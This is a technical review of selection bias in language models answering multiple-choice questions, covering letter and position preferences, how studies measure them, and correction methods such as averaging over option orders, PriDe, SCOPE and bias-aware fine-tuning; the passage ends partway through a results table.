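With four labels, the gap is 2 to 2.8 times as large as the standard deviation (RStd) for the same bias, provided that accuracy at each letter is the same in both tests. Measuring RStd takes only one run in the original order, while measuring the gap takes one run per position but compares the same questions each time.

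Neither measure separates token bias from position bias. Both tend to be small for a model that answers nearly every question correctly, because a preference for a letter or position determines few of its answers.

### Moving every right answer to one letter

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured selection bias on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which then ran ChatGPT, and 19 open models from the LLaMA, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families. For six of the models, they also moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter. The prompts had no examples, and the figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

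| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 27.0 |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 | 19.6 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 7.1 |
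| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 13.3 |

With the answer options in their original order, llama-30B scored 14 points below gpt-3.5-turbo, but it scored 3 points above gpt-3.5-turbo when every right answer was at A. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran the same test on 11 models and found a more extreme case. Llama 2 7B rose from 41.8% to 66.4% when every right answer was at A. This put it just ahead of Yi-34B on the same test, although Yi-34B had scored 73.4% in the original order. With every right answer at D, Llama 2 7B scored 23.4%.

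The correct answers in MMLU are spread fairly evenly over the four letters, so no model gains this much from a letter preference on the ordinary test. A preference still lowers accuracy, because it makes the model choose that letter on questions where it would otherwise have chosen another option.

Different models favour different letters. Falcon-40B scored highest when the correct answer was at C, and its instruction-tuned version scored highest when it was at D. Models of different sizes trained on the same data also favoured different letters, although Zheng and colleagues had expected the preferences to come from training data, in which some letters may be correct more often. Each model's preference was moderately stable across subjects. *SCOPE* (2025), which proposes a way to offset selection bias in tests, found that ChatGPT and LLaMA models most often chose the first of four options,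 while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last.

The prompt also affects these preferences. In the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, Llama 2 70B did best when the correct answer was at C, with a gap of 13.5 points, whereas in the table above it did best at B, with a gap of 7.1. A preference measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

### Letter or place

To separate token bias from position bias, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter then appeared in every position, so any remaining difference in recall between letters had to come from the letters themselves. They also removed the labels and had the model reply with an option's text, which left only position bias.

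For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, RStd was 5.5 with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. Removing the labels reduced RStd in 18 of the 20 models, and the average fell from 12.4 to 6.0. Zheng and colleagues concluded that token bias was a main cause of selection bias, and that position bias was weaker and less regular. RStd rose slightly in the two exceptions, Llama 2 13B and 70B, possibly because the two biases had partly cancelled each other out.

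Alzahrani and colleagues challenged the evidence from shuffling. They moved each option together with its letter, which also breaks the link between letter and place. Averaged over their 11 models, RStd hardly changed (7.7 before, 8.1 after), in line with the earlier result. But it rose from 8.5 to 23.7 for Llama 2 7B and fell from 11.0 to 1.9 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B. They called the experiment inconclusive, and these individual results support that conclusion. The chat model's bias looks like position bias, since it nearly vanished once the letters moved. For Llama 2 7B, the shuffling may have created bias, because an out-of-order list is confusing and the model's accuracy fell by almost 10 points.

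They then replaced the letters with four rare symbols with no natural order: œ, §, the Cyrillic letter Ze and ü. On the full MMLU, accuracy fell by between 3 and 25 points for every model, and RStd rose for 10 of the 11 models and was unchanged for the other. Models therefore have strong preferences even among symbols that rarely, if ever, appeared as answers in their training data, so these preferences can't come only from how often A or C is right in exam questions on the web.

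On three MMLU subjects, about 300 questions in all, they also shuffled the rare symbols and the option texts separately. They report that bias changed unpredictably. It did for single models, but the averages calculated from their tables are more orderly:

| Condition | Average RStd over 11 models |
|---|---|
| Rare symbols in a fixed order | 25.3 |
| Option texts shuffled, symbols fixed | 24.4 |
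| Symbols shuffled, option texts fixed | 18.2 |

Shuffling the option texts leaves each symbol in its usual position, so it shouldn't affect bias towards symbols or positions, and the measured bias hardly changed. Shuffling the symbols breaks the link between symbol and position, and it reduced the bias by about a quarter but left it large. This suggests that both kinds of bias contribute. The evidence is rough because the models got few of these questions right, and with about 75 questions per letter, chance alone would produce an RStd of around 5.

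Another weakness of the test that removes the labels is that it also changes the reply from a letter to the option's text. Alzahrani and colleagues in effect controlled for this by keeping the labelled prompt but scoring the text of each option instead of its letter. Average RStd on MMLU still fell from 7.7 to 3.7, so much of the drop that Zheng's group saw may have come from the form of the reply rather than the missing labels.

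Selection bias therefore seems to arise largely when the model has to produce a symbol. This fits token bias, but it could also fit a preference for certain positions. Experiments on models' internals suggest that they first store the answer's position and then convert it to a letter. A model that replies with the option's text may not need to store the position, in which case removing the letters would also remove any bias at that stage.

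Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers to different positions in 899 questions from Chilean teachers' exams. Some models did worse when the correct answer was D, but the researchers note that their method can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites a study of 43 models, which still favoured A after the researchers randomised the order of the options. *GYROval* describes the size of selection bias as well established and its direction as disputed.

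Indirect evidence also comes from models that write questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write questions with four options and mark the right one. LLaMA models tended to put it at A, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B. Without labels, the right answer moved towards first place in all the models. In this task, the labels seem to have weakened a position bias rather than caused it. But writing a question is a different task from answering one, and the right answer may come first simply because the model works it out before the wrong ones.

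The dispute matters little to someone who only wants a fair test score. In an ordinary prompt, each letter always appears in the same position, so both kinds of bias distort the score in the same way, and averaging over different option orders reduces both. The dispute matters more to anyone who hopes to remove the bias by changing the labels. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the RStd was 5.5 with ordinary capitals, 6.8 with lower-case letters, 8.1 with letters in brackets and 3.8 with digits.

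### Preferences decide the doubtful questions

A model with a strong preference for A doesn't choose it every time. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) proposed in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* that the order matters when the model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right. One of their example questions is what most items in retail stores are, even when on sale. The options include "overpriced" and "expensive", and both models they tested could change their answer when the order changed.

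For each question, the researchers used the answer key to find an order of the options that led GPT-4 or text-davinci-003 to the right answer and one that led it to a wrong answer, where such orders existed. On a logical deduction test with three options per question, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the original order, 97.3% with the most helpful orders and 84.2% with the least helpful. The corresponding scores for text-davinci-003 were 64.0%, 98.7% and 24.6%. Across the five tests, the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 13 to about 75 percentage points.

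These figures measure something broader than position bias, although people often cite them as its size. The most helpful order can differ from question to question, so a model's score can vary greatly even if the model has no overall preference. Suppose a model with no preference for any letter or position guessed independently at random for each of the six orderings of three options. It would be right at least once on 91% of questions and right every time on almost none, a difference of about 91 points. Its gap $\Delta$, measured with all the right answers in one position at a time, would be close to zero.

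Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested how much of the difference was systematic. They put the right answer and its main rival in fixed places, usually at opposite ends of the list, then swapped them. This reproduced 20% to 72% of the difference, depending on the model and test. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to choose its preferred answer when that answer came first and the rival last. The reverse order had this effect on text-davinci-003.

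They offer three pieces of evidence that uncertainty is involved. The accuracy gap between the best and worst option orders was larger on tests where the models made more errors. On more than 60% of the questions where reordering the options changed GPT-4's answer, it also changed text-davinci-003's, so some questions are ambiguous or hard for both. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the affected questions. That figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for the unaffected questions, since a model might answer yes for almost any question.

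Zheng and colleagues estimated each model's bias toward each letter and removed it from the letter probabilities. The predictions that changed were mostly low-confidence ones, and the new answer was usually among the model's original top two choices. So selection bias should shrink as models become more confident in their answers, whether from greater knowledge or from working out the answer first.

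### Selection bias in 2026

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the widest recent test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, published in October. It covered eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose size is not public. They moved the right answer to each of the four letters on all of MMLU and had the models write their answers. They call the result position bias, but the right answer's letter and position changed together, so they measured selection bias as a whole.

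The table shows the gap in points under four kinds of prompt, all in English and with the models' thinking modes switched off. "Direct" means the model replied with a letter straight away. "Reasoning" means it first wrote a chain of thought, prompted either by "Let's think step by step" or by five worked examples.

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
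|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less bias. The smallest model stands out, but size explains little among the others when they answer directly. Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than DeepSeek-V3.2, which is less than half its size. DeepSeek-V4's gap of 8.1 points without examples is hard to reconcile with the description of it as markedly more robust. The trend with size is clearer when the models reason first without examples. The gap then falls from 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4,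 though GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6.

The paper's conclusion about reasoning has better support. Without examples, a chain of thought reduced the gap in six of the eight models, left it unchanged in GPT-5.2 and raised it in DeepSeek-V3.2, which had almost no bias to begin with. The average gap fell from 8.0 points to 3.5. Adding five reasoning examples brought five models below 2 points, but GPT-5.2's gap rose to 8.1, the largest of any model in that setting. The paper describes bias in this setting as consistently low and doesn't explain the exception.

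Examples that show only the answer are less reliable. They made the bias worse in three models, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the right answers moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that the right letters in the examples may have been unevenly spread and given the model a preference. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that five examples lowered the average RStd on MMLU from 12.4 to 9.4 but could also change which letter a model favoured. Llama-30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with five.

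Alzahrani and colleagues tested uneven examples by giving all five the same correct letter. They report that accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points in four models, but they compare scores on three hard subjects with scores on all of MMLU. Compared with the same models' usual five-example scores on those three subjects, the changes range from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 2, and most are under 5 points. The order of examples and their letters can still strongly affect a weak model, as Qwen3-1.7B shows, but this experiment is much weaker evidence of that effect than it seems.

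#### Languages other than English

Li and colleagues used translations of MMLU for other languages, with 1,425 questions per language. All the models in this table reasoned before answering and were given no examples. The figures are again gaps in points.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
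| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Most gaps are larger than in English, and some are very large. GPT-5.2, a strong model that reasons before answering, had a low gap in English but a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, the largest of any model in that language. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. Its gaps are close to what chance would produce, because small differences between four runs of 1,425 questions are normal and the gap can never be negative.

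The largest gaps are oddly confined to single languages. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic but under 4 in every other language, and GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was more than three times its next largest. These may be real preferences, but they could also be errors in reading the written answers, since a program that missed one letter more often than the others would produce the same pattern. The replies themselves are worth checking before relying on these results.

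#### Thinking modes

Li and colleagues describe models with a thinking mode, which produces a much longer chain of thought, as nearly immune to selection bias, but they tested the mode only on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less biased with it. DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias, with a gap of 1.5 points using an ordinary chain of thought. Its accuracy was slightly lower in thinking mode, and the researchers suspect that it overthinks simple questions. Other thinking models could plausibly be nearly immune, but results from two models made by one company aren't enough to establish this.

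Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gives some further support. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, answered questions from the American law school admission test, and shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. But a random shuffle is a weak test of selection bias. The invented model that gets 80%, 60%, 60% and 40% at the four letters would score about 60% before and after a shuffle if the right answers were evenly spread among the letters. Six of Ku's models also scored above 92%, so there were few questions on which a letter preference could have determined their answers.

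### Why reasoning hardly helped in 2023

Zheng and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, on gpt-3.5-turbo only, and concluded that it didn't reduce selection bias well. RStd fell from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU but rose from 3.3 to 3.4 on ARC-Challenge. Telling the model that the options were in random order and to treat them fairly didn't help either. RStd rose to 6.1 on MMLU and 3.9 on ARC-Challenge.

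The likely explanation for the remaining bias is that the reasoning didn't help gpt-3.5-turbo answer the questions. Its accuracy went from 67.2% to 66.8% on MMLU and from 84.3% to 84.5% on ARC-Challenge. If preferences mostly affect answers the model is unsure about, reasoning should reduce bias only when it removes doubt, and here it left about as many questions in doubt as before.

Results from Pezeshkpour and Hruschka fit this explanation. When text-davinci-003 had to explain its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell by 1 to 7 points on all five tests. The explanations seemed to make the model less certain, partly because they contained false statements. It then often chose whichever of its top options came earlier in the list, or gave no answer. GPT-4, a stronger model, gained accuracy on four of the five tests. The models in the 2026 study are newer still, and developers now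 train models specifically to reason.

A chain of thought may also help because the reasoning has usually named the chosen option by the time the model writes its letter. The model then only has to copy the label, so a slight preference for A is unlikely to change the reply. This could reduce bias even when the reasoning is wrong, but none of these studies separated this effect from the effect of reaching a more confident answer.

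Reasoning can't remove doubt in the same way when a question has no right answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four instruction-tuned models with 8 to 9 billion parameters made economic choices that depend on taste for risk. The researchers estimated each model's position bias, where zero means no bias. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger bias in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that the models may have been making up reasons for choices that position had already influenced. Testers who use labelled options to study opinions or preferences should therefore vary the order even if the model reasons first.

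## Correcting for letter and position preferences

A tester can cancel a model's preference for the letter A, or for the first option, by asking each question with its options in several orders and averaging the results. This works even if nobody knows which letter the model favours, but each extra order needs another pass through the model. To save computation, a tester can instead estimate the preference once and remove it from later answers, or train the model to reduce it.

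### Averaging over orderings

Let $\sigma$ be an ordering of the options, $\sigma(j)$ the label of option $j$ in that ordering, and $P_\sigma(k)$ the probability of label $k$ as the reply. For a set $S$ of orderings, the averaged probability of option $j$ is

$$\bar P(j)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\sigma\in S}P_\sigma(\sigma(j)),$$

and the tester takes the option with the highest average. Using all $n!$ orderings needs 24 passes for four options and 120 for five. The $n$ cyclic shifts are a much smaller set, in which each order moves the last option of the previous one to the front. For the man who wants to be under water, they run puddle, bath, bucket; then bucket, puddle, bath; then bath, bucket, puddle. Each option appears once under each letter. Meta's researchers used cyclic shifts in 2022 to test Atlas, a model that looks up documents before answering. A tester who can see only the chosen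 letters can take a majority vote over the orders instead.

Across their 20 models, Zheng and colleagues found that averaging probabilities over cyclic shifts of the options lowered RStd, the spread in recall between letters, from 12.4 to 3.7 points on MMLU and raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Other sets of four orders that pair each option once with each letter worked about as well. The averaged probabilities were flatter than those from a single order, and averaging sometimes changed answers the model had given with high confidence.

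The higher accuracy reflects both the model and the averaging, so it isn't comparable with a score from one option order. A tester who only wants a fair total can often spread the right answers evenly over the letters instead. On teachers' exam questions with a roughly balanced answer key, Lelièvre and colleagues found that single-run scores were very close to the average of four runs, one for each position of the right answer. Balancing the key doesn't correct the individual answers that the preference made wrong, though.

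Averaging can also be made cheaper. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, processed the question once and reused the result for every order of the options. If the question has $q$ tokens, the options have $o$ and the tester uses $k$ orders, the share of tokens saved is

$$\frac{(k-1)\,q}{k\,(q+o)}.$$

Processing a 60-token question once for all 24 orders of its 40 tokens of options would save 57.5% of the tokens. Measured savings on four datasets were between 36% and 55%. Averaging over the orders raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but it lowered the score of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on ARC-Challenge from 55.2% to 45.5%.

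### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats each letter probability as the product of two things: a letter prior $a_k$, which is the model's preference for label $k$ whatever option it holds, and a belief $b_j$, which is the probability that the model would give option $j$ if it had no such preference. If option $j$ has label $k$ in ordering $\sigma$, then

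$$P_\sigma(k)=\frac{a_k\,b_j}{Z_\sigma},$$

where $Z_\sigma$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The prior covers both token bias and position bias, since each letter always has the same place in the list.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over the $n$ cyclic shifts, every option appears once at label $k$, so the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\sigma}\log P_\sigma(k)=\log a_k+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\log b_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\sigma}\log Z_\sigma.$$

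The last two terms are the same for every letter, so exponentiating the averages and scaling them to sum to 1 leaves only the prior. Dividing each letter's probability by that letter's prior, then scaling the results to sum to 1, gives the belief.

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. The model's probabilities based on content alone are 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y, and its letter prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

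| Order | A before scaling | B before scaling | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X at A, Y at B | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.609 | 0.391 |
| Y at A, X at B | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.778 | 0.222 |

The model wrongly picks X when X is at A. Averaging the logarithms amounts to taking geometric means, which are 0.688 for A and 0.295 for B. Scaled to sum to 1, they give 0.7 and 0.3, exactly the prior. Dividing the top row by the prior gives 0.609/0.7 = 0.870 for X and 0.391/0.3 = 1.304 for Y, or 0.4 and 0.6 after scaling. Plain averaging over the two orders also picks Y, but its probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.58 only approximate the beliefs.

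Doing this for every question wouldn't reduce the number of passes. PriDe therefore estimates the prior on a small random sample, usually 5% of the test, averages the results and applies that prior to all the other questions, which then need only one pass each. If the sample is a share $\alpha$ of the test, the average number of passes per question is $1+\alpha(n-1)$, or 1.15 for four options and a 5% sample. A test of 10,000 four-option questions would take 240,000 passes with all orderings, 40,000 with cyclic shifts and 11,500 with PriDe. The method doesn't require the right answers to the test questions.

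#### Results on 20 models

These are averages over the 20 models, without examples in the prompt. PriDe uses averaging for the questions in its sample.

| Test | Method | Passes per question | RStd | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | No correction | 1 | 10.9 | – |
| ARC-Challenge | PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15 | 5.3 | +1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | PriDe, 40% sample | 2.2 | 3.6 | +2.9 |
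| ARC-Challenge | Cyclic shifts | 4 | 2.3 | +5.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | No correction | 1 | 13.2 | – |
| CommonsenseQA | PriDe, 5% sample | 1.2 | 6.3 | +1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | PriDe, 40% sample | 2.6 | 4.3 | +4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Cyclic shifts | 5 | 2.0 | +7.9 |

PriDe removes about half of the measured bias with 15% to 20% more computation, which is worthwhile if bias is the only concern. It recovers much less of the lost accuracy. Most of the extra accuracy with a 40% sample comes from averaging on the sampled questions, so a larger sample mainly brings PriDe closer to averaging on every question, which takes a lot of computation.

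The benefit also depends on how biased the model was. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, RStd fell from 23.0 to 5.5 and accuracy rose from 35.8% to 40.2%. Llama 2 70B had little bias to remove, and PriDe increased that bias, raising RStd from 4.1 to 5.7 on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC-Challenge.

Estimates of the prior hardly changed when the sample grew from 2% to 20% of the test, and they transferred reasonably well between subjects. Zheng and colleagues estimated a prior on one of five areas (the four subject groups of MMLU, and ARC-Challenge) and applied it to the others. This still reduced bias, but it could slightly lower accuracy when the areas were very different, as when a prior from the humanities was applied to ARC. They advise estimating the prior again when the subject changes, since this takes little computation.

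#### When the assumption fails

PriDe assumes that the model's belief in an option doesn't depend on the option's letter or the order of the list, and that the letter prior doesn't depend on the order either. Using one prior for a whole test also assumes that the model's letter preference is the same for every question.

If that last assumption is wrong, the correction can create errors. Suppose the prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B comes from other questions, but on this one the model has no letter preference and correctly favours X, giving 0.6 to X at A and 0.4 to Y at B. Dividing by the prior and renormalising changes these to 0.39 and 0.61, so the corrected answer is Y, which is wrong. A confident correct answer would stay the same, because this prior changes the odds between the two options by a factor of only 2.3.

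The order of the options may also change the model's beliefs about them, because the model processes each option with access only to the earlier ones. For example, an option may look better after a weak rival than before it, and a fixed letter prior cannot describe that effect.

### Fewer changed answers or less lopsided ones

If PriDe's assumptions held exactly, dividing by the right prior would make a model choose the same option in every order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found that the division barely reduces how often answers change with the order. The study tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and measured separately how often answers change and which letters the changing answers favour.

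Their argument starts from the cyclic shifts. If the model picks the same option in every shift, its answers fall once on each letter. Only questions with changing answers can make the letter counts uneven. Let $F$ be the share of such questions, $f$ the distribution of all answers over the letters and $g$ the distribution for the changing questions alone. Then

$$\text{SD}(f)=F\times\text{SD}(g),$$

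where SD is the standard deviation across letters. Suppose one model changes its answer on 10% of four-option questions and replies A every time on those. Another changes on 50%, replying A 40% of the time and each other letter 20%. Both have an SD of 0.043, although one is five times as likely to change its mind.

They compared PriDe with a method that asks each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. The table covers tests with at least four options. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy as the letter of the right answer changes. Ranking changes are the share of model pairs that swap places in the ranking when the options move.

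| Method | Gap, points | Ranking changes, % | Change in accuracy, points | Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | 15.4 | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 | 10.6 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 | 10.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and asking in both directions each roughly halve the gap, but PriDe does this mainly by spreading the changing answers more evenly over the letters. It stopped answers from changing on 3.5% of questions but caused them to start changing on another 2.7%. Asking in both directions stopped changes on 15.9% and caused them on 0.9%. PriDe left leaderboard rankings as unstable as before.

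About two in five of the answers that stopped changing under the two-order method were wrong. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen the same wrong option most often across the orders, so the method mostly revealed an existing mistake.

Reversing a four-option list swaps A with D and B with C. Averaging over the two orders therefore cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both A and D. On average, about half of a model's preference remains, which explains why dividing by the prior first narrows the gap further.

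Ok and colleagues didn't establish whether PriDe's limits come from order-dependent beliefs, preferences that vary by question or errors in the estimate. Guda and colleagues also found that PriDe can leave answers inconsistent. Across three small models and four datasets, it lowered RStd by 24% on average but nearly tripled the variance of each option's probability across orderings. Both results count against the idea that a model has stable beliefs and one fixed letter preference, though that idea predicts well which letters a model will favour.

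A simpler estimate of the prior did no worse than PriDe's. It uses the ordinary average of each letter's probability over the sampled questions and orders, instead of geometric means. In the example with X and Y, this gives 0.693 for A, close to the true 0.7. Ok and colleagues measured a gap of 8.2 points with this estimate, compared with 9.6 for PriDe.

### Measuring the preference with empty prompts

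A tester can also measure the letter preference with a prompt that has no content. In 2021, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which replaces the test input with a placeholder such as "N/A", records the probability of each possible answer, and divides later probabilities by these values. According to *SCOPE*, this stabilised GPT-3's results on prompts with solved examples by an average of 5 percentage points.

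Estimating the preference from an empty prompt takes very little compute, but it assumes the model has the same preference when it answers a real question. PriDe avoids this assumption by using real questions for its estimate. Ok and colleagues note that in text classification, estimates from content-free prompts can make results worse.

*SCOPE* uses empty prompts in another way. The tester sends the model 1,000 prompts such as "You must choose one. If you had to pick, which would it be?", each followed by meaningless options, and counts how often it chooses each place. The tester then puts right answers more often in the places that the model avoids. If the model chooses place $i$ with probability $p_i$, the right answer goes there with probability

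$$q_i=\frac{1/p_i}{\sum_j 1/p_j}.$$

A model that ignored the question and followed only its preference would then be right with probability

$$\sum_i p_i q_i=\frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j}\le\frac{1}{n}.$$

If a model's preferences for the four places were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the right answer would go in those places 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time, and the model would pick it by luck 19.2% of the time.

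Ordinary random placement already gives a lucky-hit rate of exactly $1/n$, whatever the model's preference, although *SCOPE* presents its upper limit of $1/n$ as a guarantee of fairness. Its method pushes the rate below chance, and further below for more biased models. The paper reports a rate of 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, compared with 25% under random placement. A biased model therefore loses marks both because its preference spoils some answers and because the test puts the right answers in positions it rarely chooses. This is a reasonable stress test but a poor estimate of how the model would do on an ordinary exam.

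*SCOPE* also removes the labels and tends to place the wrong option most similar to the right answer far away from it. In a trial with Claude 3 Haiku, keeping these two options apart lowered the rate at which the model chose the wrong one from 42.2% to 33.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

The researchers ran 500 CommonsenseQA questions through Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times each. The last column below adds up two of their categories.

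| Method | Right all five times | Wrong all five times | Right at least three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 337 | 34 | 419 |
| *SCOPE* | 398 | 59 | 417 |
| PriDe | 368 | 32 | 435 |
| Majority vote over ten orders | 389 | 33 | 435 |

They conclude that *SCOPE* strikes the best balance. It produced the largest number of consistently right answers of these four methods, but also the largest number of consistently wrong ones, and the number of questions the model usually got right hardly changed. The majority vote came within nine questions of *SCOPE* on consistently right answers and had 26 fewer consistent mistakes.

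*SCOPE* needs the answer key to decide where the right answer goes, so it can correct a test score but can't help someone who wants the model's answer to a new question.

### Training against the preference

Fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice questions doesn't by itself remove selection bias. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions with the right letter as the target. Afterwards, its accuracy was 65.7% when every right answer was at A, but 45.6% when every right answer was at B.

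They suspected that the model had learned to produce letters without connecting them firmly to the options. Their remedy was to train it to write the option's text as well, for example "B. Whirlpool bath" instead of "B". This alone disappointed them, since bias fell in the 7-billion-parameter model but rose in the 13-billion one. They then gave the letter extra weight in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

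$$L=L_{\text{letter and text}}+\beta\,(1-p)^{\alpha}\,(-\log p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right letter, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. The factor $(1-p)^\alpha$ makes the extra weight small when the model already gives the right letter a high probability.

The full method, Point-wise Intelligent Feedback (PIF), also pairs the text of an incorrect option with a randomly chosen letter and trains the model to give that combination a low probability. The table shows the average change in MMLU accuracy, in points, when all correct answers were moved to one letter. All the models replied with only a letter.

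| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Letter and text | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Letter and text, extra weight on the letter | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| PIF | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The evidence that better symbol binding caused the improvement is weak. Xue and colleagues measured binding by how often a model chooses the same option across all orderings (PPA), and PIF raised this only from 78.9% to 80.8% for the smaller model and from 80.5% to 81.0% for the larger. They also show that PPA tends to rise when bias falls, but a letter preference lowers PPA directly, so reducing that preference would raise PPA even if binding stayed the same.

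Guda and colleagues trained models without an answer key, using a loss that penalises changes in an option's probability between orderings. A model could satisfy this by giving every option the same probability, so they added a penalty for spreading probability evenly. Training only a small set of added weights, they reduced the variance across orderings by 59% on average and the share of answers that changed when the list was reversed by 53%, but RStd by only 8%. On other datasets, the trained models' answers remained more consistent, but RStd rose sharply in several cases. A model can evidently become more consistent overall without treating the letters more equally in the original order.

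#### Rewarding the same choice in every order

Reinforcement learning has a model write answers and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind PriDe, used it in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. They gave the model each question with its options in five orders: the four cyclic shifts and the reverse of the original. A reply gained one point if it was correct and lost one if it was wrong. It gained or lost another depending on whether it matched the option chosen most often across all five orders. Training compared each reply's score with the average for the whole group, so a reply that was correct only in a favourable order was reinforced less.

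The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training, tested on all 24 orders of each question's options. Consistency here is the same measure as PPA. GPQA consists of very hard science questions, and TinyMMLU is a small sample of MMLU.

| Model and prompt | GPQA, accuracy | GPQA, PPA | ARC-Challenge, accuracy | ARC-Challenge, PPA | TinyMMLU, accuracy | TinyMMLU, PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
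| Original, direct answer | 27.3 | 40.0 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 54.2 | 68.9 |
| Original, reasoning first | 24.5 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 62.4 | 74.3 |
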